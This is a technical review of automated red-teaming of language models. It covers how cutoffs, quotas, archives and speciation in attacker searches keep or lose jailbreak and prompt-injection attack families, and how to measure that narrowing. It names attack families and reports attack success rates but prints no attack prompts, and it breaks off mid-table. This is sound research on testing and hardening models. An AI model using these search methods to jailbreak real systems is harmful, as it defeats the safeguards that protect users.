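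Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, changed the target instead of the reward formula. After every 1,000 training steps, they trained the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far and reset the attacker to its starting state. The old attacks then scored poorly, so the attacker had to find others. After 5,000 steps, they trained a final attacker on the prompts from all the rounds. The whole procedure took about 6% longer than ordinary GFlowNet training.

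Yun and colleagues compared the two methods by training a separate copy of a target model on each method's attacks, then testing each copy against the other method's attacks. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the new attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while the ordinary attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on the new ones. The paper presents this as a more than 400-fold improvement, but 0.07% is so close to zero that a small change in it would greatly change the ratio. The 31.28% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across three seeds. The averages over four targets, 28% and 0.24%, are steadier and support the same conclusion.

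The weaker method would have ranked higher on ordinary attack success rate (ASR). Against the four targets before any safety training on these attacks, the GFlowNet attacks succeeded about 97% of the time and the new method's attacks about 89%. The new method's lower success on easy targets was the tradeoff for finding attacks that the GFlowNet method had missed.

Yun and colleagues also found that prompts could look varied by the usual measure of meaning yet all concern one type of harm. In their examples, the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts were all about privacy, while the new method's prompts covered 6 of 11 harm categories. They therefore introduced *categorical distance*, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories. These categories describe the subject of an attack, so an attacker could cover all 11 with a single attack family.

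Training the target against attacks the search has already found makes those attacks harder to find again, much as a stricter cutoff would. New kinds of attack still have to reach only the original score, whereas a stricter cutoff would make them harder to find too.

### Strictness and sharpness

A cutoff's *strictness* determines which attacks pass, and the reward's *sharpness* determines how strongly training favours those that do. Dymetman studies sharpness for a pass/fail reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty's weight acts as a temperature, so lowering it makes the reward sharper.

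In the ideal solution, passing multiplies an attack's original probability by e^(1/β). If 4% of the original model's attacks pass, the trained model's pass rate is 24% at β = 0.5, 86% at 0.2 and 99.9% at 0.1. Passing attacks keep their relative frequencies at every β, so if the original model wrote one three times as often as another, the trained model does too. As β approaches zero, the trained model approaches the original model with its failures removed.

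A sharper reward would therefore not reduce variety among the attacks that pass, and a stricter cutoff would remove only the attacks it excludes. Real training falls short of this because a language model usually can't reproduce the ideal mixture exactly, so training selects among imperfect versions.

Dymetman illustrates the problem with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One imperfect model passes 93% of the time and stays close to the ideal mixture. Another passes 98% of the time but produces the same output 88% of the time. With a mild reward, the first is better. By Dymetman's formula, the second becomes better once β falls below about 0.06, because its extra five percentage points outweigh the penalty for losing variety. Lowering β further, which sharpens the reward, pushes training towards fewer and fewer outputs. Dymetman demonstrates this only in toy examples, but the same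 pressure should apply to any attacker trained with a pass/fail reward.

As a remedy, Dymetman suggests training the model to cover all the passing outputs instead of rewarding it for a high pass rate. Lee and colleagues do something similar in their second stage, where they train the attacker to imitate every saved prompt that passed. A red team can add this step to almost any search that stores its attacks. But the new attacker will inherit any imbalance in the stored set. If 90% of the passing prompts belong to one attack family, about 90% of the new attacker's prompts probably will too, unless the team draws equal numbers from each family for training.

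## Working out which attack families a cutoff will keep

Attack families differ in size, average score and how much their scores vary. A single cutoff for all attacks can therefore keep most of one family and none of another, and moving the cutoff can change which family does best.

### One cutoff, three families

Suppose a search has scored 1,000 attacks from 0 to 100, and the scores within each family follow a bell curve. Family A has 900 attacks with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Family B has 80 attacks with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20. Family C has 20 attacks with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The table shows how many attacks from each family should pass.

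| Cutoff | A | B | C | B's share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 80 | 20 | 8% |
| 50 | 450 | 32 | 20 | 6% |
| 60 | 143 | 18 | 10 | 11% |
| 70 | 20 | 8 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 80 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 73% |

Each figure is the family's size multiplied by the share of its bell curve above the cutoff. For B, a cutoff of 70 is 25 points above the mean, or 1.25 standard deviations. About 10.6% of a bell curve lies above that point, and 10.6% of 80 is about 8.

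At a cutoff of 50, C has the highest pass rate (98%) and B the lowest (40%). At 80, B has the highest (4%), while C's is about 3 in 100,000. The strictest cutoff therefore favours B, the most variable family, even though it has the lowest average, and almost eliminates C, which has the highest average.

The scores at which the order changes can be calculated. Two families pass at the same rate when the cutoff is the same number of standard deviations above both means. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, that happens at:

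t = (μ₁σ₂ − μ₂σ₁) / (σ₂ − σ₁)

This gives 55 for A and B, 65 for B and C, and 70 for A and C. Above the crossing point, the more variable family always has the higher pass rate.

The expected number of survivors can make the risk of losing a family look smaller than it is. At a cutoff of 70, family C has 0.5 expected survivors and a 63% chance that none of its attacks pass. At 80, even family A, with 900 attacks, has a 30% chance of losing them all. A lost family returns only if the attacker produces it again or the program has stored its attacks.

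A tester can make the same table from a real log by labelling each attack with its family and counting how many in each family pass at several cutoffs. Counting is safer than the formula if the scores don't follow a bell curve. Predictions for small families are uncertain with either method. If C's true standard deviation were 4 instead of 5, the expected number passing at 70 would be 0.1, and if it were 6, the expected number would be 1.0. Twenty scores are too few to determine which standard deviation is right.

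### When a single cutoff gives the largest gain

B's scores may vary because its attacks differ in quality, or because the judge and the target are erratic. Plant breeders face the same problem when they select from several families at once. Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, extend the breeder's equation to cover it. For families numbered k, their result amounts to:

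total gain = Σ γₖRₖ + Σ (γₖ − πₖ)μₖ

Here πₖ is the family's share of all candidates, γₖ is its share of those selected, Rₖ is the gain within the family, and μₖ is its mean. The first sum is the gain within families. The second is the effect of moving towards families with better or worse averages.

In their worked example, two groups of equal size have the same true quality, but one has much noisier measurements, with a heritability of 0.36 against 0.81 for the other. Noise spreads the scores out, so when a breeder keeps the top 10% by raw score, 72% of the selected plants come from the noisy group, and the gain is 1.19 standard deviations of true quality. With the best separate cutoff for each group, only 28% come from the noisy group and the gain rises to 1.36.

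The difference grows as selection gets stricter. If the breeder keeps the top 1%, 95% of the plants kept under a single cutoff come from the noisy group, when the best share would be 5%. Separate cutoffs then raise the gain by 42%. When Melchinger and colleagues kept 25%, separate cutoffs improved the gain by less than 10% in every case they examined. They also cite a 1984 finding by Hill that stricter selection takes more animals from the more variable group.

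If a breeder sets a separate cutoff for each family, the best cutoffs are the raw scores that predict the same true value in every family. Otherwise, the breeder could raise the gain by swapping the weakest plant selected from one family for a more promising plant rejected from another. A single cutoff on predicted values is therefore best. These predictions, called BLUPs, move each score towards its family's average, and move it further when the scores are less reliable. Raw estimates (BLUEs) generally need a different cutoff for each family.

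For attacks that stay in their family when rewritten, the equivalent prediction for the rewrites' average score is the family's mean plus h² times the attack's advantage over that mean. Suppose h² is 0.5 in families A and C but only 0.25 in B. A B attack that scores 80 should then have rewrites that average about 54, while a C attack that scores 62 should have rewrites that average 61. To require a predicted average of 60, the raw cutoff would have to be 70 for A, 60 for C, and 105 for B, which is above the scale's maximum.

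| Rule | Parents from A | From B | From C | Expected mean of the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of at least 70 | 20 | 8 | 0.5 | 59.6 |
| Predicted average of at least 60 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 61.9 |

### Why the largest gain can still lose a family

The better rule for gain eliminates B, which probably contains the highest-scoring attack. The best of B's 80 attacks should score about 94, compared with 82 for the best of A's 900. If B's heritability is low because the judge makes mistakes, losing the family may not matter much. But if B's attacks really work and rewriting spoils them, the search has dropped its most serious finding, which could go in the report even though it makes a poor parent. Scoring B's best attacks several more times would help distinguish the two cases.

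Melchinger and colleagues show that a weaker group can quickly disappear even when the breeder maximises gain correctly. If the other group's mean is about one genetic standard deviation higher, a group that starts with 10% of the candidates keeps less than a tenth of that share after selection. Larger groups lose as much of their share if the breeder keeps only 1% of all candidates. They recommend separate cutoffs for new breeding material and elite lines because the new material tends to perform worse.

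A group can also shrink because breeders know too little about it. Predictions from sparse data stay close to the group's average, so few of them reach a high cutoff. If two groups are equal in size and quality but their prediction accuracies are 0.50 and 0.68, keeping the top 1% reduces the less accurately predicted group from half of the total to about a tenth. A newly discovered attack family has the same disadvantage because the tester has few results for it.

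### Quotas and separate cutoffs

The simplest way to keep a family is to reserve places for it. In the example, taking the best 10 attacks from each family amounts to cutoffs of about 73 for A, 68 for B and 60 for C. These 30 parents average 72.7 points, compared with 75.3 for the best 30 overall. All 1,000 attacks average 49.8, so the quota reduces the selection differential by about a tenth.

A smaller quota that guarantees C two places and leaves the other 28 open to all families lowers the parents' average score by only about a tenth of a point, because C's best attacks score just below the cutoff. The drop is larger for a family that scores far below the others, or when many small families each have reserved places.

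Badly chosen quotas can make selection worse than not selecting at all. In one of Melchinger and colleagues' examples, 20% of candidates come from a group with a mean of 0 and the rest from a group with a mean of 2. If the breeder keeps the best 45% of the poorer group and the best 1.25% of the better one, 90% of the selected candidates come from the poorer group, and the expected result is 0.70 below the original average.

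Quotas also depend on the labels. If a tester lists two versions of one trick as separate families, that trick gets twice as many places.

### Optimum-contribution selection

Breeders can also limit how closely related the parents are, without naming any families. *Controlling Coancestry and Thereby Future Inbreeding by Optimum-Contribution Selection* describes this method, which decides how much each candidate should contribute to the next generation. If cᵢ is candidate i's share of the offspring, uᵢ its predicted value and Kᵢⱼ its relatedness to candidate j, the program solves:

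maximise Σ cᵢuᵢ, subject to Σ Σ cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ ≤ a chosen limit and Σ cᵢ = 1

In an attack search, similarity between attacks could replace relatedness. Suppose one attack scores 90, a near-copy scores 87, and a different kind of attack scores 80. The similarity is 0.9 between the first attack and its copy, 0.1 between either of them and the third, and 1 between any attack and itself. Keeping the best two selects the first attack and its copy, with an average score of 88.5 and an average similarity of 0.95. If average similarity is limited to 0.6, the best solution gives two-thirds of the rewrites to the attack that scored 90, one-third to the one that scored 80, and none to the copy. The average score falls to 86.7.

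In simulated breeding programmes, accepting this small early loss often leads to larger gains later. *Evolutionary computing to assemble standing genetic diversity and achieve long‐term genetic gain* found that optimum-contribution selection overtook truncation selection within 10 to 25 generations. Optimum-contribution selection took 50 to 75 generations to exhaust the available diversity, while truncation selection took fewer than 40. A third method, which planned how to combine useful stretches of chromosome, gained more slowly but kept more diversity than either.

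*Pre-selection against a lethal recessive allele in breeding schemes* shows that much of the benefit of optimum-contribution selection over truncation can come at the start. The simulations set inbreeding to rise by 1% per generation in later generations under every method. Between the first two generations, however, it rose by about 2.5% under truncation and 1.6% to 1.7% under optimum-contribution selection. In a search, rare attack families are easiest to lose in the first rounds.

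The limit has to apply when the program chooses parents. In simulations of laying hens, *Assessment of long-term trends in genetic mean and variance* found that the best form of optimum-contribution selection roughly halved the rate of inbreeding and doubled the effective population size. Choosing parents by truncation and then avoiding matings between relatives gave no long-term advantage. By analogy, if a search has already selected near-copies as parents, pairing them carefully will not bring back the attacks it discarded.

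Results vary with how breeders use the method. In *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs*, using it only to reduce inbreeding lowered inbreeding slightly, with no notable loss of gain.

A red team's main difficulty is measuring similarity. Breeders have pedigrees and genetic markers, but a program that compares prompts by meaning may treat rewordings of the same trick as unrelated. The method also limits only the average similarity, so it can meet the limit and still drop a particular attack family.

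### Archives and RainbowPlus

An archive has a separate cell for each kind of attack, so attacks compete only with others of the same kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) adapted this idea from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm published in 2015. The program picks an existing attack from anywhere in the archive, then picks a cell for the new attack, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. It prompts the attacker model to rewrite the existing attack to fit that cell. Samvelyan and colleagues found that rewriting attacks only within their own cells worked less well, so good ideas from one cell help in others.

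Borrowing between cells can also fill the archive with copies, because the categories overlap and the program doesn't check that each attack fits the cell it was written for. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed a filter that rejected rewrites too similar to their parents, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 92% to 99%. But a measure of shared wording also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused its most effective prompts across many cells. A full archive may therefore contain few attack families.

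*RainbowPlus* admits attacks using a fixed cutoff of 0.6 instead of making them compete for a single place in each cell. It chooses the cell for each batch of attacks at random, so every cell gets about the same number of attempts. In the three-family example, this would remove A's advantage in numbers, but the same cutoff would still apply to every cell. With 1,000 attempts per family and a cutoff of 80, about 40 attacks from B would pass, compared with one from A and probably none from C. The original design would keep C's best attack whatever it scored. A program could combine the two rules by keeping the best attack in each cell as well as every attack above the cutoff.

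Dang and colleagues tested four admission cutoffs against Llama 2 7B Chat, with three 50-round runs per cutoff. The last column of the table is the product of their two results. This calculation is based on the assumption that the success rate is the share of stored prompts that worked, as their explanation of the results implies.

| Admission cutoff | Prompts stored | Success rate | Successful prompts |
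|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 210 | 66% | 139 |
| 0.4 | 159 | 81% | 129 |
| 0.6 | 133 | 89% | 118 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 94% | 96 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.8 improved the success rate by 28 percentage points but reduced the number of successful prompts by almost a third. Dang and colleagues recommend 0.6 as a balance. They reported only the number of prompts stored and the success rate for each cutoff, so their results don't show which kinds of attack were lost at higher cutoffs.

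They also suggest a cutoff of 0.7 or more against models with strong safety training. This could hurt coverage, since few attacks score high against such models and many cells might stay empty. Another option is to generate more attacks. At a cutoff of 0.6, raising the batch size from 10 to 30 increased the number of stored prompts from 120 to 429 and lowered the success rate only from 91% to 87%, though it required about three times as many attempts.

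The main comparison with *Rainbow Teaming* provides little evidence about the variety of the full *RainbowPlus* collection. Both methods had a diversity score of about 0.84 against most targets, but Dang and colleagues used only the highest-scoring prompt from each *RainbowPlus* cell because the measure was slow to compute. The thousands of other prompts could include many close variants.

### Speciation in ToxSearch-S

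Speciation forms the groups during the search, so the tester doesn't have to define them beforehand. Shelar and Desell (2026) added speciation to *ToxSearch* and named the new version ToxSearch-S in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*.

The program measures the distance between two prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in the prompts' meaning count for 70% of the distance, and differences in eight moderation scores of the target's answers count for 30%. The highest-scoring prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance to that leader is below 0.25, and otherwise goes into a reserve of up to 500 prompts. The program regularly checks whether prompts in the reserve can form a new species.

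Each species can have at most 25 active members, and the program moves the lowest scorers out when a species exceeds that limit. The limit works like a separate cutoff for each species. If the three families in the example were species, the program would keep A's attacks scoring above about 69, B's scoring above about 55, and all 20 of C's. The program also removes species with fewer than five members and stops breeding from a species that has produced no improvement for seven generations.

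In five runs of 50 generations, ToxSearch-S reached a peak toxicity of about 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the original *ToxSearch*. The median of the ten best prompts was 0.66, compared with 0.45. Each run produced between 12 and 28 species and covered more topics than the original search did. (The paper also mentions a maximum of 1.0, so the exact peak is unclear.)

A later comparison did not confirm the higher peak. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, compared *ToxSearch*, ToxSearch-S and *RainbowPlus* over seven runs each, with about 1,000 scored prompts per run. The peaks did not differ significantly, and ToxSearch-S had the lowest median. It also had the lowest best-so-far scores over the whole run. Reserving places for weaker species is expected to slow progress.

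The diversity results depended on the measure. Among the 50 most toxic prompts in each run, those from *RainbowPlus* were further apart on average, while those from ToxSearch-S formed more clusters. Shelar and Desell interpret the clusters as distinct kinds of behaviour. But their clustering method needs about three similar prompts to form a cluster and leaves isolated prompts out, so 50 completely different prompts would form no clusters. *RainbowPlus* may have had fewer clusters because it produced fewer close variants.

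The number of species is also a poor count of attack families. When Shelar and Desell ran ToxSearch-S on four parallel workers, it produced significantly more species from the same number of prompts, but no reliable increase in peak toxicity. They attribute the extra species to the order in which results reached the program. The themes of the highest-scoring species varied between runs, so a single run probably misses many of them.

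Long searches could behave differently. In these runs no species ever merged, and few seem to have lasted long enough to stop improving.

### Families that nobody put on the list

A common objection to archives is that their cells cover only kinds of attack someone has already thought of. Shelar and Desell use this objection to argue for speciation, and Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. each list fixed categories as a limitation of their own methods.

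Fixed cells can hide a new family in two ways. An attacker that always receives one of ten named styles is unlikely to write an eleventh. If it does, the program files the attack under the style it requested. Suppose nobody knew about family C and its attacks went into A's cell. With one place per cell, the program would almost certainly keep A's best attack, at about 82, over C's best, at about 69. *RainbowPlus* would keep the C attacks that passed its cutoff, but under A's label, so a count of filled cells would not reveal them.

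Speciation reduces this problem only if its distance measure can detect what is new. In ToxSearch-S, when two answers receive identical moderation scores, the second prompt joins the first one's species if the cosine similarity of their meanings is above about 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical. This is a loose standard, so a new trick applied to a familiar topic could easily join an existing species and compete for its 25 places. One old trick applied to two unrelated topics could also form two species. Lowering the distance limit would separate more tricks but also split more families by topic.

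The objection is a reason to add to a list of known families rather than abandon it, because without any cells, C's attacks would compete against all the others in one pool. A search could give each known family its own cell and keep a reserve for attacks that fit none of them, with a few parents guaranteed to come from the reserve each round. To fill the reserve, the attacker would have to make some attempts with no assigned style, and a separate classifier would have to label the results. Someone would also need to read the reserve regularly, since a classifier trained on the old list has no label for a new family.

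## Detecting when a search is narrowing

A search can lose variety while its attack success rate (ASR) rises, so a red team that logs only the ASR may prefer a narrower search. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested two reduced versions of a search for prompt injections. The version that only developed attacks from an initial analysis succeeded on 45.5% of attempts and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The version that only looked for new kinds of attack succeeded on 40.0% and found 81.

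### Distances between attacks

The average distance between attacks is usually the average of the cosine distances between their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Cosine distance is 0 for two identical attacks and about 1 for two unrelated ones.

An average can hide how the attacks are grouped. Suppose a set of eight attacks contains four copies each of two unrelated attacks. Of the 28 pairs, 16 have a distance of 1 and 12 have a distance of 0, so the average is 0.57. Eight attacks that all differ from one another by 0.57 have the same average. The Vendi score, which Zhao and colleagues used, separates the two cases. A program divides the table of similarities by the number of attacks and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which add up to 1. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) then defines the score as:

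Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

This gives 2.0 for the first set and 5.3 for the second. According to *The Vendi Score* (2022), a score of m means a set is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items.

Flaws in the embeddings affect both measures. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) notes that longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, so an attacker that starts writing longer prompts can appear to have narrowed its search. Rewording causes the opposite error by making repeated tactics look diverse. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers that did well on standard diversity measures, although the researchers often found only a small set of tactics when they read the attacks.

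Other measures compare wording directly. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how much of each prompt's wording appears in the others, so a higher value means less variety. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting Self-BLEU with two measures of repetition, because the three correlate only weakly with one another. Measures of wording can miss narrowing altogether if the prompts share few phrases.

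### Family shares, entropy and concentration

Labelling each attack with its family gives a more direct measure. If pₖ is the share of attacks in family k and there are K families, two common summaries are:

- normalised entropy: −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K, which is 1 when all families are equally common and 0 when only one is left
- concentration index: Σ pₖ², the chance that two randomly drawn attacks belong to the same family

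Dividing 1 by the concentration index gives an effective number of families, just as the earlier formula gave an effective number of parents. He et al. report both entropy and 1 minus the concentration index, because entropy is more sensitive to rare families and the concentration index is more sensitive to the largest ones.

The first of Tava's two studies shows what these summaries can miss. The table gives each family's share of successful attacks, pooled over three training runs. The last two rows are calculated from all seven unrounded family shares, with K set to 8 to allow for "Other".

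| | Untrained attacker | First 3 updates | Last 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 20 | 541 | 5,616 |
| Hypothetical framing | 0% | 14% | 63% |
| Format transformation | 65% | 53% | 16% |
| Instruction override | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| Four other families | 5% | 16% | 13% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Concentration index | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The trained attacker's successes were more varied than the untrained attacker's by both measures. The untrained attacker had only 20 successes, too few for rare families to appear. One dominant family also replaced another, but this change doesn't affect either measure because both are calculated only from the sizes of the shares, regardless of which family each share belongs to.

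Counts of families need even more care because they tend to rise with the number of successes. The last three updates produced successes from at least six families, compared with three for the untrained attacker, but a random 20 of the later successes would contain only about four families on average. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) therefore also compares attackers at equal numbers of successes. Its main measure is *coverage*, the share of techniques on a published list that succeeded at least once. Coverage ignores how often each technique succeeded, so the paper adds a measure of how much the techniques differ between pairs of successful attacks.

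Labels also cover only one aspect of an attack. When He and colleagues used two attacker models, the entropy of the injection methods was almost the same (0.77 and 0.78), but the entropy of the consequences was 0.59 for the weaker model and 0.90 for the stronger one. A log of methods alone would not have shown that the weaker model kept causing the same few kinds of harm.

### Attack diversity retention

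Tava tracks narrowing with *attack diversity retention* (ADR), which compares the attacker's current variety with its variety before training. Let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance between all pairs of attacks written for behaviour b after update u. Then:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Both sums cover the same behaviours, and update 0 is the untrained attacker. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the ADR was 0.60 and the attacks had lost 40% of their spread. The calculation leaves out very short and very long attacks, as well as the attacker's own refusals.

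Comparing attacks only within a behaviour stops a change of topic from counting as variety. However, an attacker could still have a high ADR if it used the same eight tricks on every behaviour. An attacker that repeated one trick within each behaviour would have a low ADR, even if it used a different trick for each one. To see whether the tricks vary between behaviours, a tester also needs to measure the distance between attacks on different behaviours.

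### Three runs with a pass/fail reward

In the first study, Tava trained the attacker and target together in three runs with different random seeds. Each of the 12 rounds had two attacker updates, using the pass/fail reward described earlier, followed by one target update. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours held out of training. The success rates below are against the original target, so they show how much the attacker improved, unaffected by the target's training.

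| Run | Final ADR (95% interval) | ASR@1, before and after | Largest family's share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 4% → 85% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0% → 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0% → 77% | 32% |

The three runs lost almost the same amount of spread but ended with very different mixes of families. Run 1 finished with an effective number of about 1.6 families and run 3 with about 3.9. A red team that watched only ADR would have missed this difference, and one that watched only family shares might have overlooked run 3's loss of spread.

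A short trial would also have been misleading, because ADR initially rose in two runs. It reached 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two in run 2. Separate checks after eight updates gave ADRs of 1.08, 0.84 and 0.79. ADR first fell below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates, but in run 1 it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. It first stayed clearly below 0.75 for three updates in a row starting at update 20 or 22, depending on the run.

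Near-copies rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. A filter for duplicates would therefore have caught only part of the narrowing.

Longer prompts account for some of the fall. Average length grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1, and when Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ADRs were 0.68 to 0.72. Tava also looked at intermediate results before deciding when to stop, which can make the intervals look more certain than they are.

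### Fixed target, trained target and half learning rate

In the second study, Tava looked for the cause by running three versions of the training, called *arms*, from the same seed for 24 attacker updates. One kept the target fixed, one trained it alongside the attacker as before, and one did the same with half the attacker's learning rate, which makes each update smaller.

| Arm | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 | Attacks that succeeded, after 12 | After 24 |
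|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Target trained alongside | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

Halfway through, training the target seemed to preserve most of the attacker's variety, but by the end that advantage had almost gone. The attacker kept more variety when the target was trained at half the rate, partly because it had made less progress. Among checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.71 with the target trained at half rate, 0.87 at the full rate, and 0.64 with a fixed target. Each average comes from only one to four checkpoints, but they give little reason to think that slower training protects variety at a given level of success.

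Attacks on different behaviours also became more similar, which ADR does not measure. The average distance between them fell from 0.232 to between 0.124 and 0.178.

### Six possible causes

**Training the target** delayed narrowing in this comparison, although it could narrow a search if it closed off most of the attacks that used to work. The arm with a fixed target fell below 0.75 after 10 updates, compared with 16 when the target also trained. Each target update was small, though, at about 12 optimisation steps. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that attackers were more likely to settle on a few strategies when the target was not updated. Attackers trained alongside a single target often narrowed too, while training with many different targets helped. The paper gives no diversity figures for these comparisons.

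**Some attacks may work better than others**, and any search that follows success could then narrow toward them. As already mentioned, attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often. This advantage appeared in every arm and was no smaller just after a target update. Attacks that shared the most common four-word opening also succeeded 5 to 16 points more often. It is unclear from the records whether the advantage comes from the attacks themselves, a weakness in the target or a preference of the judge.

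**The reward could reinforce that advantage** by making successful kinds of attack more common in the next round. In the first study's runs, successful attacks were less varied than all valid attacks in all 72 updates, including the first. In the second study, the average distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the average distance between all valid attacks. Hypothetical framing made up about 7% of all attacks in the first three updates of the earlier runs and 41% to 74% in the last three.

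A modest advantage in success rate may have been enough to displace attacks that still worked. Late in the arm with a trained target, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for other attacks. By the end, 83% to 88% of attacks used that opening. Training at first favoured attacks with the common opening and later penalised the others. This fits the GRPO weights described earlier, which penalise failures more heavily once most attacks in a group succeed.

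The evidence for reinforcement is still indirect. The 72 comparisons come from only three runs, so they aren't independent, and Tava did not measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, a family's overrepresentation among successes poorly predicted how much it would grow in the next update. Narrowing was also much slower than it would be if each update copied the successes. If successes have 80% of the full spread and each update reproduces only that spread, ADR falls to 0.64 after two updates. The earlier runs took more than 20 updates to reach about that level.

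Tava rules out **random selection of training examples** as a cause of narrowing. Each attacker update used a random sample of at most 512 attacks with nonzero weights. This sample had almost the same variety as all valid attacks on the same behaviours. In the earlier runs, each attack family's share of the sample differed from its share of all weighted attacks by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

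Very large updates were not necessary for the attacker to settle into a narrow range of attacks, since the half-rate arm had only small updates and still lost about 30% of its spread. Large updates may have made the narrowing start earlier, because the arm with the largest early updates was also the first to narrow.

Part of the fall comes from how it was measured. After adjustment for length, the final ADRs were 0.57 with a fixed target, 0.68 with a trained target and 0.84 at half the learning rate. Broad family labels missed some of the narrowing. In one earlier run, the concentration index fell from 0.400 to 0.277, which suggests more variety, but the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130. A measure based on three-word sequences barely changed in any arm because it was already at 0.95 out of 1 in the first round.

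Most plausibly, some attacks had an advantage and the reward increased it, but Tava did not test this by changing the reward. Each arm had only one seed, and the seed does not fully control a run. The first two arms had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. All the results also depend on one judge and one embedding model.

### What the runs imply about the cutoff

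The two studies show that an attacker's search can narrow under a fixed pass/fail rule. Neither varied the cutoff, so they don't show whether a stricter rule would have narrowed the search more.

A strict cutoff might narrow the search because GRPO gives a large weight to a group's only success. In the first three updates of the earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive weight. In the last three, they supplied only 2% to 8%, but the attacks were still growing more alike. Isolated successes therefore can't fully explain the narrowing, although they may have set its early direction.

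A red team with a graded judge can use its stored attacks to estimate how much variety different success cutoffs remove. It can calculate the average distance between attacks that score at least 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and divide each result by the average for all attacks on the same behaviours. If the ratios were 0.95, 0.85 and 0.65, the strictest cutoff would be removing much more variety in that round than the most lenient. The team would still need to run separate searches to find out how this affects later rounds.

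*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a training method whose reported loss of diversity Tava set out to reproduce. Its judge graded the target's answers from 0 to 1, and the attacker was rewarded with that score and a separate one for the quality of its prompt. The attacks still narrowed to a few framings, so narrowing can happen without a pass/fail cutoff. Unlike Tava's attacker, this one was given a strategy in its instructions, and the prompt score partly rewarded following it, which may itself have limited variety.

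Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent narrowing by controlling the attacker's *token entropy*, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are for the next piece of text. One method added a bonus for higher entropy, and another, called OPEFO, rebalanced the training updates to keep entropy steady.

| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
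| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus improved every measure of variety but lowered the success rate by about ten points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the surface details varied more but the set of strategies was still narrow. A larger bonus made the text incoherent. High token entropy is therefore weak evidence that a search is still exploring different attack families. The study gives no matching figures for the untrained attacker, so its loss can't be compared with Tava's on the ADR scale.

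Narrow attacks may also have limited what the target learned. Training with AdvGRPO reduced the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench test from 18.8% to 4.7%, but the success rate of a collection of jailbreaks in a different style fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may be one reason.

### How a yes/no test can miss narrowing

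In the first study, Tava counted an attacker as narrowed only if the whole 95% interval for its ADR was below 0.75 and its attacks remained effective. The half-rate arm in the second study ended with an ADR of 0.705 and an interval of 0.631 to 0.782. Because the interval extended above 0.75, the arm would not have counted as narrowed under this test.

The same data show a loss of about 30% of the original spread, with an interval of 22% to 37%. A run passes the test only if its loss is clearly greater than a quarter. It may fail because the loss was small, or because the loss was large but uncertain. In the first study, run 1 had an ADR of 0.67 after eight rounds but failed because its interval reached 0.754.

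A yes/no result also hides gradual change. An attacker whose ADR fell steadily from 1.00 to 0.76 would pass every check. Tava therefore bases the second study's conclusions on the continuous values and uses the 0.75 threshold only to describe timing. The length-adjusted result for the half-rate arm, 0.84 with an interval of 0.70 to 0.96, still suggests a loss, though a smaller one.

### What to log each round

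A red team should save a set of attacks from the untrained attacker before the search starts, or from the first round if the search is evolutionary. Later samples should use the same behaviours, number of attacks per behaviour, sampling settings and embedding model. The figures in the last column come from Tava's second study and its reanalysis of the earlier runs.

| What to log | Warning sign | What happened in Tava's runs |
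|---|---|---|
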